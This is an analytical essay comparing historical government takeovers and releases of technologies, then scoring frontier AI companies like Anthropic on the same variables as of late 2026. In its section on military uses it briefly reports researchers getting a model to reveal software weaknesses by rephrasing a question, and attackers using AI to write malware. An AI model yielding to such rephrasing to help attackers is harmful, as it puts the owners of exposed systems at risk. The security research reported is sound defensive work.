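Governments took over technologies with small civilian markets more often, as the hypothesis predicts. But the size of the civilian market separates takeovers from releases no better than secrecy does, and less well than military importance or emergence in war. The hypothesis has four exceptions instead of two, because the US took over radio and Germany took over Junkers although both had mostly civilian customers.

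The hypothesis works well only if we judge some markets by their size and others by who was buying. If we score radio and Junkers low because their markets were small in absolute terms, takeover happened in six of seven cases with a small market and one of four with a large one, a difference of 61 percentage points. But recombinant DNA's market was also small in absolute terms, and scoring it low too cuts the difference to 42 points. If we also score public-key cryptography by its market in 1977, when nobody was selling it, the difference falls to 17 points.

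Emergence in war differs most between the takeover and release cases, but there are good reasons to doubt it causes takeover. Aircraft first reached a large scale in the First World War, and that war can't have put much direct pressure on British ministers in 1971. The variable also nearly duplicates nationality. All six cases outside the United States score high on it, and four of the five American ones score low. Within the United States it doesn't predict takeover at all, since aircraft emerged in war and stayed private, while radio emerged in peace and the Navy took it over.

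The difference could also be chance. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.09 for emergence in war, but that is the best result of seven comparisons, and with that many, at least one was likely to look fairly good by luck.

### Matched pairs

Counts like these mix together cases that differ in many ways. A matched pair compares two cases that are alike on nearly everything, so that any difference in outcome has fewer possible explanations. Eight pairs in the table differ on exactly one of the six variables:

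| Pair | Only difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Junkers and Crypto AG | Junkers had the larger civilian market | Takeover of both |
| Rolls-Royce and French aircraft | Rolls-Royce had the larger civilian market | Takeover of both |
| Rolls-Royce and US aircraft | Rolls-Royce had the larger civilian market | Takeover of Rolls-Royce only |
| British nuclear work and Power Jets | Nuclear work needed more capital | Takeover of both |
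| Power Jets and Crypto AG | Power Jets had state money | Takeover of both |
| Recombinant DNA and US radio | Recombinant DNA had state money | Takeover of radio only |
| Public-key cryptography and US radio | Cryptography had the greater need for secrecy | Takeover of radio only |
| Computers and recombinant DNA | Computers had more military importance | Both stayed private |

None of these pairs supports the hypothesis about civilian markets. In every pair where only the market differed, the government took over the technology with the larger market. War can explain the two pairs that include radio, since the United States was at war in 1917 but not when it left DNA research and cryptography in private hands.

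American and French aircraft score the same on all six variables, but France nationalized most of its aircraft makers and the United States did not. Something outside the six variables, such as the French government's election promise to nationalize war industries, must explain the difference.

Comparing the same technology at two dates also holds many things constant. War and a small civilian market would both have predicted a takeover of Rolls-Royce in 1944 instead of 1971. The company's finances fit the actual timing much better.

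American railways in the two world wars are a similar pair. The government took them over in December 1917, and the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* reports that a 1918 law guaranteed their return within 21 months of a peace treaty. Martorelli (2024) notes that in the Second World War the government seized them only formally, for about three weeks during a labour dispute. The railways had much the same owners, customers and military uses in both wars, so being at war was not enough to cause a long takeover.

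Financial trouble may be the most important missing variable. Junkers and Rolls-Royce are the only firms with mainly civilian customers that a government took over in peacetime, and both had failed or were close to failing. But we noticed this pattern by looking at the exceptions, so it needs testing on other cases.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A takeover may need several conditions at once, which would make counts of one variable at a time misleading. The sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in the 1980s to study such combinations. Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, recommend it especially for studies of 10 to 50 cases.

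The method looks for conditions that are necessary, meaning the outcome never happens without them, or sufficient, meaning the outcome always happens with them. Rubinson and Ragin give the example of HIV, which is necessary for AIDS but no longer sufficient, because treatment now prevents most infected people from developing the disease.

To test whether a condition is necessary for takeover, we calculate the share of takeovers that had it, which QCA calls its consistency. Military importance at birth and emergence in war each score 6 of 7, or 0.86. Rubinson and Ragin treat scores above 0.9 as "almost always necessary", so both conditions fail the test. With only seven takeovers, a single exception is enough to fail, and radio is the exception for both. Radio's score on military importance is disputed, and if we decide that navies were its main early buyers, all seven takeovers meet that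 condition and its consistency rises to 1.

Sufficiency takes more steps:

1. List every possible combination of conditions in a "truth table". Six yes-or-no variables give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 rows.
2. Put each case in its row and check whether all the cases in a row had the same outcome.
3. Find two rows that had the same outcome and differ on one variable, and drop that variable for cases like them.
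4. Repeat until nothing more can be dropped.

The eleven takeover decisions fill 10 of the table's 64 rows. American and French aircraft share a row but had different outcomes, a contradiction in QCA terms. Rubinson and Ragin advise researchers to recheck the cases for a scoring error or a missing condition. Adding nationality as a condition would remove this contradiction but double the table to 128 rows.

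British nuclear work and Power Jets differ only on capital, so capital drops out for them. Junkers and Crypto AG differ only on the civilian market, so the market drops out. The result is four "recipes" for takeover:

| Recipe | Cases |
|---|---|
| State origin, military, emerged in war, secret, small civilian market | British nuclear work, Power Jets |
| Private origin, military, emerged in war, secret, low capital | Junkers, Crypto AG |
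| Private origin, military, emerged in war, high capital, not secret, large civilian market | Rolls-Royce |
| Private origin, not military, emerged in peace, low capital, not secret, large civilian market | Radio |

Four recipes for six takeovers are barely shorter than a list of the cases. We can simplify them further only by guessing the outcomes for some of the empty rows, the combinations that no case has. If we assume those combinations would follow the same pattern, military importance and secrecy together are sufficient for takeover. All four cases with both ended in takeover, out of seven takeovers in total.

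But the combination of secrecy and wartime emergence fits those four cases equally well, because every case that was both military and secret also emerged in war. Ragin uses a similar example about welfare states in his lecture slides. If every country with strong left-wing parties also has strong unions, we can't tell whether the parties produce generous welfare on their own or need the unions' help. To separate the two explanations of takeover, we would need a secret military technology that emerged in peacetime and that a government could have taken from private owners.

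QCA requires a separate analysis of the technologies that stayed private, since the reasons for leaving a company alone may not be the opposite of the reasons for taking it over. Computers, recombinant DNA and public-key cryptography all emerged in peacetime, needed little capital and had mainly civilian customers. American radio had the same three features, and the Navy still took it over. If we add peace at the time of the decision as a fourth condition, radio no longer fits and the other three still do. All three are American, though, so nationality could again be the real reason.

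Researchers disagree about how far to trust QCA on small samples. *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Arel-Bundock 2022) used computer simulations and found that the method often needs large datasets to recover even a fairly simple causal model. Other critics worry that it finds patterns in random data, and have proposed limiting the number of conditions for a given number of cases. *A Phantom Menace* (Mkrtchyan and Thiem) rejects those limits because random data can always happen to match data from a real causal process. That is a fair objection to the limits, but it doesn't help us tell which kind of data we have. Rubinson and Ragin call the method descriptive, so the recipes summarize these cases and can't establish why the governments acted.

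### Why a regression would fail

A logistic regression estimates how much each variable changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each variable. Here the rarer outcome, staying private, happened only four times, so with six variables there is less than one case per variable. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) found the evidence for this rule weak, but also found that small samples exaggerate the strength of associations.

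A more basic problem is statistical separation, in which some combination of variables perfectly predicts the outcome for part of the data. In nine of the eleven cases, either emergence in war or civilian market is high, but not both. Both variables are high only for Junkers and Rolls-Royce, and governments took over both companies.

Suppose the software adds the same amount to the effects of both variables and subtracts it from the starting odds, on the regression's logarithmic scale. The predictions for the nine other cases stay the same, but the predicted probability of takeover rises for Junkers and Rolls-Royce. Each repetition improves the fit, so there are no finite best estimates. The software may still report estimates, but they depend on when it stops.

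A method called Firth's correction keeps the estimates finite, and van Smeden and colleagues found that it makes them more accurate. But it can't fill in the missing combinations, so the answer would still depend heavily on assumptions about cases that never occurred.

With few cases, a regression can fit well and still reveal little about which variables matter. In *An Introduction to Crisp Set QCA*, Grofman and Schneider (2009) analysed 16 countries to explain which had generous welfare states. A regression with four variables misclassified only one country, yet none of the four was statistically significant. One variable alone, whether a country had a corporatist industrial system, classified the countries just as well.

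### Scoring the decisions to let go

Decisions to release a technology need a separate table because the government already owned the technology in those cases. A release counts as lasting if all of the technology left government hands and stayed out. Atomic energy does not count because the government kept the weapons, and Landsat does not count because Congress reversed its release.

| Case | State origin | Military at birth | Emerged in war | Capital | Secrecy | Civilian market | Lasting release |
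|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's telegraph | H* | L | L | L | L | H* | Yes |
| Radio, 1919–20 | L | L* | L | L | L* | H* | Yes |
| Atomic energy | H | H | H | H | H | L* | Partial |
| Synthetic rubber | L | L* | H | H | L | H | Yes |
| Space launch | H | H | L* | H | H* | L* | Yes |
| ARPANET and NSFNET | H | H* | L | L | L | H | Yes |
| Landsat | H | L | L | L | L* | H* | No |
| GPS | H | H | L* | H* | H* | H | No |

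State origin and secrecy separate these cases best, and lasting release was less common when either was high, as we would expect. The government made a lasting release in three of the six cases with high state origin and in both cases with low state origin, a difference of 50 percentage points. It did so in one of the three cases with high secrecy and four of the five with low secrecy, a difference of 47 points. With only eight cases, neither difference is statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.46 for each). For both military importance and capital intensity, the government made a lasting release in two of four cases when the variable was high and three of four when it was low, a difference of 25 points.

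The civilian market does little to separate takeover from release. Outcomes split four to two among technologies that score high on it and one to one among those that score low. Morse's telegraph and Landsat score the same on all six variables, but private companies expanded the telegraph network while Landsat went back to the government.

A private operator's expected earnings explain this difference better than the type of customer does. Telegraph companies could charge for messages, but Landsat's sales did not cover its running costs. This explanation also fits the partial release of atomic energy, since power companies could sell electricity from reactors, but the state was the only legitimate customer for bombs. The explanation is persuasive but relies partly on hindsight, since in 1845 the Postmaster General thought the telegraph would never pay for itself.

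### Does any result survive?

The results for takeover might depend on one famous technology, on the definition of takeover or on disputed scores. The next table gives the takeover rate for high cases minus the rate for low cases, in percentage points. For the civilian market the subtraction is reversed, so a positive number always supports the usual prediction.

| Variable | Original | Without British nuclear work | Counting compelled supply as takeover | Lowest and highest after changing disputed scores |
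|---|---|---|---|---|
| State origin | −21 | −38 | −36 | −88 to 44 |
| Military importance at birth | 42 | 38 | 54 | −7 to 88 |
| Emergence in war | 61 | 58 | 75 | 21 to 80 |
| Capital intensity | 18 | 10 | 43 | 4 to 50 |
| Need for secrecy | 30 | 25 | 13 | −7 to 61 |
| Small civilian market | 30 | 25 | 50 | −57 to 88 |
| At war when deciding | 18 | 10 | 43 | −7 to 30 |

Removing British nuclear work changes little. Removing American atomic energy from the release decisions weakens both leading results there. The difference falls from 50 points to 40 for state origin and from 47 to 30 for secrecy.

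Counting compelled supply as takeover matters more. Hanna, in *History of Nationalization in the US*, defines nationalization as bringing private assets "under public authority", which is broad enough to include directing production without owning the factories. American aircraft then count as taken over, so every technology with a small civilian market ends in takeover, as does every technology that emerged in war. The contradiction between American and French aircraft also disappears. This is the best evidence for the civilian market hypothesis, but it supports a weaker claim, that when the armed forces are the main customer, the government tends to take at least some direct control of production.

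The last column shows how far each result moves if we choose the disputed scores to make it as weak or as strong as possible. The civilian market's effect can reverse completely, because seven of its eleven scores are disputed. Only emergence in war and capital intensity keep the same direction throughout, partly because they have fewer disputed scores. Nobody is likely to defend these extreme combinations in full, but smaller changes can also alter the ranking.

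Adding cases also changes the differences. In July 1918 President Wilson took control of "each and every telegraph and telephone system", according to the proclamation quoted in Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010). Telephones and railways both had huge civilian markets, emerged in peace and needed a lot of capital. If we add their wartime takeovers to the table, the difference for emergence in war falls from 61 points to 36, and for a small civilian market from 30 to about 18. The difference for capital intensity rises to 26 points, level with that for being at war.

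In every check, takeover was more common among technologies that emerged in war, but the lead of emergence in war over the other variables does not hold up. Changing only radio's score for military importance raises the difference for military importance to 78 points, above the 61 for emergence in war. The result for emergence in war also fails within the United States, so using it to predict what an American government will do would be risky. The ranking in the original hypothesis does not hold up either. Its claim that capital separates takeover from release poorly is true in the original table, but not if we count compelled supply or add telephones and railways.

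### Control without ownership

All these comparisons assume that ownership is the right outcome to predict. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that governments end up controlling the strategic uses of important technologies whatever path they take. The US government let the internet become commercial, for example, but runs classified military networks that are physically and logically separate from it. It lets private companies launch rockets, but it licenses them and was the main customer for early commercial ventures.

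The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI. It treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a range of controls, and gives more weight to who has custody of a model, who may use it and who decides when to release it. A government might also get much of the effect of ownership by controlling something companies need. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that a government project which monopolized computing power could in effect ban others from training frontier models, without nationalizing any company.

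The nineteen cases support a modest version of this argument. Sixteen ended at step 1 or higher on the control scale, which means at least purchasing, export or secrecy rules. The exceptions are recombinant DNA, Morse's telegraph and the forerunners of the internet. Governments have usually exercised some special control over strategic technologies, so we hardly need six variables to predict that they will.

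The stronger claim, that governments always end up controlling strategic uses, depends on what control means. If it means deciding how their own armed forces use a technology, the claim is true of almost anything they buy, strategic or not. The claim is sometimes false if control means stopping rivals from using the technology. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* counts cryptography among its examples, but the American government failed to keep strong encryption from foreign users and dropped most of its export controls in 2000. The essay acknowledges that the technology spread beyond the reach of regulation.

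Owning a company also has financial consequences that controlling the use of its technology does not. Britain could already influence how its forces used Rolls-Royce engines before it took over the company in 1971, but after the takeover taxpayers also had to pay for the company's losses and its next engines. Forecasters therefore need to consider ownership when predicting who will finance a technology, though they can reasonably ignore it when predicting military access.

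## Where frontier AI stands on each variable

Frontier AI scores low on state origin, military importance at birth and emergence in war, and high on capital intensity, need for secrecy and civilian market. None of the nineteen historical cases has this combination. The scores below describe the United States in early December 2026 and follow the same rules as the historical scores. As before, an asterisk marks a disputed score.

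| Variable | AI's score | Most similar case on that variable |
|---|---|---|
| State origin | Low* | Integrated circuits, which companies developed largely with their own money |
| Military importance at birth | Low | Recombinant DNA, which began as civilian research |
| Emergence in war | Low | Radio, which companies ran for years before 1917 |
| Capital intensity | High | The atomic bomb, which took 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year |
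| Need for secrecy | High | Public-key cryptography, which officials tried to keep from foreigners |
| Civilian market | High | Computers, which businesses bought in far larger numbers than the government did |
| At war when deciding | Low | French aircraft in 1936, when France faced a rearming rival but was at peace |

### Public research, private models

The US Office of Naval Research helped pay for the perceptron, a simple neural network of the 1950s, and public grants supported university research on neural networks for decades afterwards. But companies built today's models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, in 2017. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then spent private money making such models large enough to be generally useful.

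A perceptron could learn to tell simple patterns apart, but it was not a general AI model, just as a transistor was not an integrated circuit. General AI models therefore have a private origin if we date them from the first working version. Someone who thinks neural networks are the real invention would give AI a high score for public origin, like the one recombinant DNA gets for its public grants.

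The government has no frontier lab of its own to keep or release, so the decision it faces is whether to take one over. It also lacks the advantage Britain had over Power Jets, whose main factory the state already owned. The leading AI labs rent computing power from other companies or build data centres with investors' money.

### Civilian beginnings and military uses

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and prohibited military use until January 2024. No army commissioned the first general models or was their main buyer, so AI scores low on military importance at birth.

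The armed forces now use AI heavily. In June 2026 the Department of War (the Defense Department) announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the department planned to stop relying on a single supplier.

AI's cyber capability gives officials another reason for concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's warning to investors that attackers had already used AI to find vulnerabilities, write malware and evade detection. But defenders also need AI that can find vulnerabilities. Amazon researchers reportedly got Anthropic's Fable 5 model to reveal software weaknesses by rephrasing a question. Dozens of security executives replied that any model built to write secure code can do this.

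AI's low score for military origin is correct under the rule but probably understates how much officials care about it. Most technologies that began as military ones were still important to the armed forces when a government decided who should own them, so origin was a fair substitute for military importance at that point. It worked badly for radio, which started with mostly civilian customers but had become vital to the Navy by 1917. AI has also become more important to the military since it began, and faster than radio did.

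### Rivalry without war

General AI models came into wide use after American troops left Afghanistan, so the technology did not emerge in war. The United States and China compete intensely, but they are not fighting, and Congress has not declared war.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but that he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026). In September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents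 (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

These talks make a crisis somewhat less likely, but both governments still want to be ahead. A more detailed agreement could increase state control, because each side would want to check what the other's companies were training. Such checks would not require governments to own the companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using safety assessments before large training runs, usage reports from data centres and an international inspection agency.

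Germany and France took over aircraft makers in peacetime, so the absence of war doesn't rule out a takeover of AI companies. But French officials thought private owners were failing to modernize, while American AI companies lead the world. International rivalry is therefore also a reason for the US government to leave them alone. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, points out that the US restricts chip exports to protect a lead measured in months, and that disrupting its own labs would shrink that lead.

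### The cost of staying at the frontier

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Of this, $213.8 billion depends on contractual conditions or can be terminated, and some payments run until 2045 (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*). About $70 billion is due within a year (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*).

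If American GDP is roughly $32 trillion a year, these sums compare with the threshold for high capital intensity as follows:

| Amount | Dollars | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for high capital intensity | $32 billion | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's commitments due within a year | $70 billion | 0.2% |
| Its commitments without conditions or termination rights | $682 billion | 2.1% |
| All its commitments | $895 billion | 2.8% |

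One company's bills for one year therefore come to 0.2 percent of GDP, which is twice the threshold and about half of the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Google, OpenAI, Meta and others are building too, so the industry invests at least that much each year.

High costs led to state ownership in the 1940s because private investors would not pay. Curtiss-Wright, for example, refused to own an engine plant in 1940 because it expected military orders to stop. AI investors are paying because they expect civilian demand to keep growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its initial public offering in November raised another $81 billion, the most on record.

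That expectation could be wrong. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second, mainly because computing power on short contracts was expensive. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Rolls-Royce had promised engines at a fixed price, and then its costs rose. An AI company could have the opposite problem if it has promised to buy computing power for years and the price of its product keeps falling.

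jhallard describes how this could lead to state control. Investors become nervous about a lab, perhaps because of a dispute with the government, and it can no longer raise money to meet its computing commitments. Its failure would hurt the cloud companies that supply it, so the government guarantees its debts and demands board seats in return. This is an invented scenario, and Anthropic is nowhere near it. The company's cash and the proceeds of the share sale come to about three times what falls due in the coming year. But financial trouble preceded the takeovers of Junkers and Rolls-Royce, so it deserves as much attention as any of the six variables.

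### What one leading firm would cost

Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its shares rose 17 percent on their first day of trading, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the resulting value at about $1.75 trillion. By 4 December the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

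| Price used | Value of the company | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 19 November | $1.5 trillion | 4.7% |
| End of the first day | $1.75 trillion | 5.5% |
| 4 December | About $2.2 trillion | 6.8% |

This calculation depends far more on the share price than on the exact size of the economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimates that the economy was growing at 4.3 percent a year, and the shares rose by much more than that in a day.

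Britain paid about 0.15 percent of its GDP for Rolls-Royce's gas turbine business. Even at the first-day price, Anthropic would cost more than thirty times as much relative to the economy. A closer comparison is the $15.9 billion that the US government spent on all its industrial plant in the Second World War, about 7 percent of 1944 GDP.

The public cost of a takeover also includes the investment that the state must then carry. At the first-day price, the full calculation for Anthropic looks like this:

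1. Shareholders receive $1.75 trillion.
2. The government acquires the company's cash, which is a little over $200 billion with the proceeds of the share sale. The net price falls to about $1.5 trillion, or just under 5 percent of GDP.
3. If customers stay, their payments roughly cover running costs, as they did in the third quarter, and the government has to find little more at first.
4. If customers leave, the government could have to pay for all $895 billion of commitments itself. The total then rises to about $2.4 trillion, or between 7 and 8 percent of GDP.

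The government could resell the company later, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce, but only if it was still worth buying.

### Control at a discount

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the government might get control of a company for much less than it would cost to take all of it. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" for any private property the government takes, but it does not require the government to take the whole company. Suppose a company has 100 million identical shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them costs $200 million, while taking 51 percent costs $102 million and still lets the government choose the board.

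Anthropic's shares are not identical. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out two special classes of stock that carry power but no claim on profits:

- **Class F.** A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.
- **Class T.** A trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

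If the government bought 51 percent of the ordinary shares, it would therefore pay roughly $890 billion and own most of the company, but cast only about a quarter of the votes and be unable to choose most of the directors. If it took the two special classes of shares instead, it could run the company without owning any of its economic value. That would still be a takeover by the definition used here, because it would give the state exclusive operation.

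Porcaro expects compensation for the special shares to be more than zero, since control of Anthropic is worth something, but possibly far less than the company's market value. Ordinary shareholders might have a weak claim, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors can put its stated mission ahead of profit. But a court could be suspicious of such an unusual move, and shareholders would certainly sue. The Supreme Court's 1952 steel ruling also suggests that a president would need a law from Congress first.

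No court has tested this argument, so the low price is speculative. Still, a government would not necessarily pay an AI company's market value. Power Jets' owners, for example, received far less than the jet engine was worth.

The price of a takeover also depends on the company. A nonprofit that owns 26 percent of OpenAI appoints OpenAI's whole board, so OpenAI has a similar weakness. Google's AI lab and xAI are parts of much larger companies, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, was worth about $1.9 trillion in mid-November. A government that wanted only the lab would have to separate it from the rest of the company, which Britain found impossible with the military side of Rolls-Royce.

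### Secret models and open ones

Frontier AI scores high on need for secrecy because an attempt to stop export is enough for a high score. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new Anthropic models, and the company took both offline for all users. The restriction closed the market only briefly, and a newer version, Fable 5.2, is now among the strongest models on public sale. The leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released.

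Other developers catch up quickly. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap may be larger for the abilities that worry officials most. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap in cybersecurity was about twice as long.

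GCHQ's secrecy about public-key cryptography gave Britain a lead of a few years at most before academics found the same ideas. Secrecy about an AI model seems to give a lead of only months. If a government took over a lab to protect one model's abilities, free downloadable models would soon have similar abilities, and the government would keep its lead only if the lab kept producing better models.

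As with nuclear energy, knowledge alone is not enough to build a frontier AI model. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain for AI computing have only one to three companies, while the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government can count and guard advanced chips, as it can plutonium, so controlling chips is more promising than controlling ideas. But chips have far more legitimate users than plutonium, and running a trained model takes many fewer chips than training it.

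Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is a more serious problem for private ownership. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of lab security. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met even the third, which should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to protect weights from hostile states without government help.

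A government can help an AI company without owning it, and the company could accept the kind of security rules that defence contractors already follow. The case for ownership would become strong only if the company refused such rules or repeatedly failed to follow them.

### Revenue, users and the military share

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. More than a billion people use AI.

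The military share of these sales must be small. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, but the company's revenue still rose from about $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third. Even if the federal government had supplied all of the first-quarter revenue and kept paying the same amount, other customers would still account for more than 70 percent of third-quarter sales. AI therefore scores high on the civilian market variable by a wide margin.

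Makers of integrated circuits began with the government as their only customer and took about five years to earn most of their revenue from other customers. AI companies found civilian customers first, so the armed forces never had the bargaining power of a main buyer.

Anthropic's civilian sales did not protect it from the export restriction in June, which removed two products from American customers as well as foreign ones. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that foreign buyers could respond by moving to suppliers in their own countries, and a takeover might have the same effect.

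### The nearest cases

Counting how many of the six variables differ gives a rough measure of how closely AI resembles each decision to take. Five of the eleven cases differ from it on three variables or fewer:

| Case | How AI differs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Needs much more capital | Left private, with export controls |
| US radio, 1917 | Needs more capital and more secrecy | Takeover for the war |
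| Recombinant DNA | Private origin, more capital, more secrecy | Left private |
| Junkers, 1933 | Not military at birth, emerged in peace, more capital | Takeover |
| Rolls-Royce, 1971 | Not military at birth, emerged in peace, more secrecy | Takeover |

If AI follows the closest match, public-key cryptography, it will stay privately owned but subject to export controls, which is what the US government has mostly tried so far. Those controls might work better for AI because training a frontier model takes more capital. Foreign programmers could use the published encryption method for free, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Their small number makes them easier to supervise and gives a government less reason to buy them.

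The American telephone system was not among the original cases, but it is just as similar to AI as the closest of them. It was private, civilian and expensive, and it differs from AI only in that the government saw little need to keep the technology secret. President Wilson took it over in 1918, and Congress gave it back the next year. The two cases most similar to AI therefore had different outcomes, and the telephone takeover came during a war. Two cases are weak evidence for any forecast, but they suggest that the United States would leave AI private in peacetime and might take temporary control of it in a major war.

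Whether the government took over AI in such a war would also depend on what it needed. In 1917 and 1918 it took over whole networks when it wanted to direct existing capacity, but relied on contracts when it wanted new aircraft. Data centres are existing capacity, and the government could decide whose work they do without owning them. Contracts would make more sense for better models, which have yet to be built.

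Frontier AI has a high need for secrecy and requires a lot of capital. Governments took over four of the five technologies with the first trait and three of the four with the second. But every technology they took over in these two groups had emerged in war and was important to the military from the start. Neither is true of AI, so these rates probably overstate its chance of takeover.

Changing AI's disputed score on origin makes little difference, because the nearest cases become public-key cryptography and recombinant DNA, which both stayed private. Scoring military importance by present use matters more, because Junkers and Rolls-Royce, which governments took over, then come as close to AI as public-key cryptography does. Each of the three differs from AI on two variables. Both firms were short of money, so the worrying combination for an AI company would be military dependence and financial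 trouble.

Three of the six scores describe how AI began, so they cannot change. Capital intensity is unlikely to fall below the threshold soon. Military buyers would have to spend more than $17 billion a quarter with Anthropic alone to outweigh its present customers. Secrecy could change fastest, since officials can impose or lift a restriction within days. If open models caught up completely, officials might decide that restrictions were pointless, and AI's scores would then match the telephone's exactly. War is not one of the six variables, but it could begin just as suddenly, and the telephone and radio cases suggest that it would matter more.

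### Staff who can leave

The six variables treat a technology as something a government can acquire. Much of a frontier lab's value is in what its employees know, which a government cannot seize. Anthropic ended its first trading day worth about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors were paying mostly for products its staff had yet to develop.

jhallard argues that labs have no reliable recipe for a better model. They depend on researchers' judgement about which experiments to trust, and much of this is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot fully write down. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers move easily between labs. Meta hired leading researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and had still not rejoined the top American labs when the essay appeared in 2026. Money alone evidently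 doesn't assemble a good team, which is discouraging for a government that hopes to replace one.

The takeover imagined in the essay fails gradually. Officials force a lab to train a version of its model that doesn't refuse certain requests, and the lab obeys but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers resign within a month, their teams need reorganizing, and other projects slow down. Investors and customers notice. By the time the government has full control, another company has the best models.

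Anthropic's history shows that researchers will leave over a disagreement. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. Many Anthropic employees can also afford to leave. Palazzolo notes in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that Anthropic's IPO was about to make many of them millionaires, if not billionaires. Some may leave even without a takeover, given the bitter split that Nolan (2026) describes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* between the company and the AI safety movement that helped create it.

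The US Army got the ENIAC computer it had paid for, but not the company that its chief designers went on to start. A government that seized an AI lab would likewise get the current model and the data centres, but not necessarily the researchers' later work. At the present pace, an open model would match the seized one in about three months. That would matter for cyber operations, but it might not matter for every purpose, because armed forces often prefer a reliable system to the newest one.

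In some circumstances, employees have less power than this suggests. A small group of researchers could start a competitor in 2021, but a new lab now needs far more computing power, which a determined government could withhold. Employees who quit could join an existing rival instead, unless the government had taken over the whole industry. Some depend on visas. In a major war, many might stay because they wanted to help, as scientists did on the Manhattan Project.

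Automation could make frontier labs easier to take over, even without a war. Anthropic reports in its prospectus, quoted by Nolan, that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research. Mowshowitz interprets automated AI research as the core of the company's business plan. jhallard compares a lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated work. The second would be much easier to take over, because a government could replace any executives who resigned and keep using the models. If labs do automate this way, a government that wanted control of a working frontier lab would do better to wait than to act now.

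## How far governments have gone in controlling frontier AI

By December 2026 the US government had restricted who could use some AI models, threatened to make one lab supply the armed forces on the Pentagon's terms, and discussed owning shares in several labs. It had not taken over any lab, and no measure that took effect went beyond step 1 on the control scale.

| Date | What the government did | Step | Outcome |
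|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Signed a military contract with Anthropic | 1 | Broke down in early 2026 |
| February 2026 | Threatened Anthropic with compelled supply | 2 | Remained a threat |
| March 2026 | Excluded Anthropic's products from military systems | 1 | Upheld in September, rehearing requested |
| June 2026 | Restricted exports of two Anthropic models | 1 | Closed the market only briefly |
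| June–July 2026 | Discussed taking shares in AI labs | 3 | No known stake |
| September–October 2026 | Made a voluntary accord with AI companies and set up a task force | 0 | Task force's deadline is February 2027 |

AI's scores predict roughly this result. Public-key cryptography, the original case closest to AI, also stayed private under export controls. But the agreement is partly circular, because AI's high score on need for secrecy comes from officials' export restrictions, which are themselves a step 1 measure. The absence of a takeover is better evidence, though only four years have passed since ChatGPT's release, and private companies ran American radio for about two decades before the Navy took it over.

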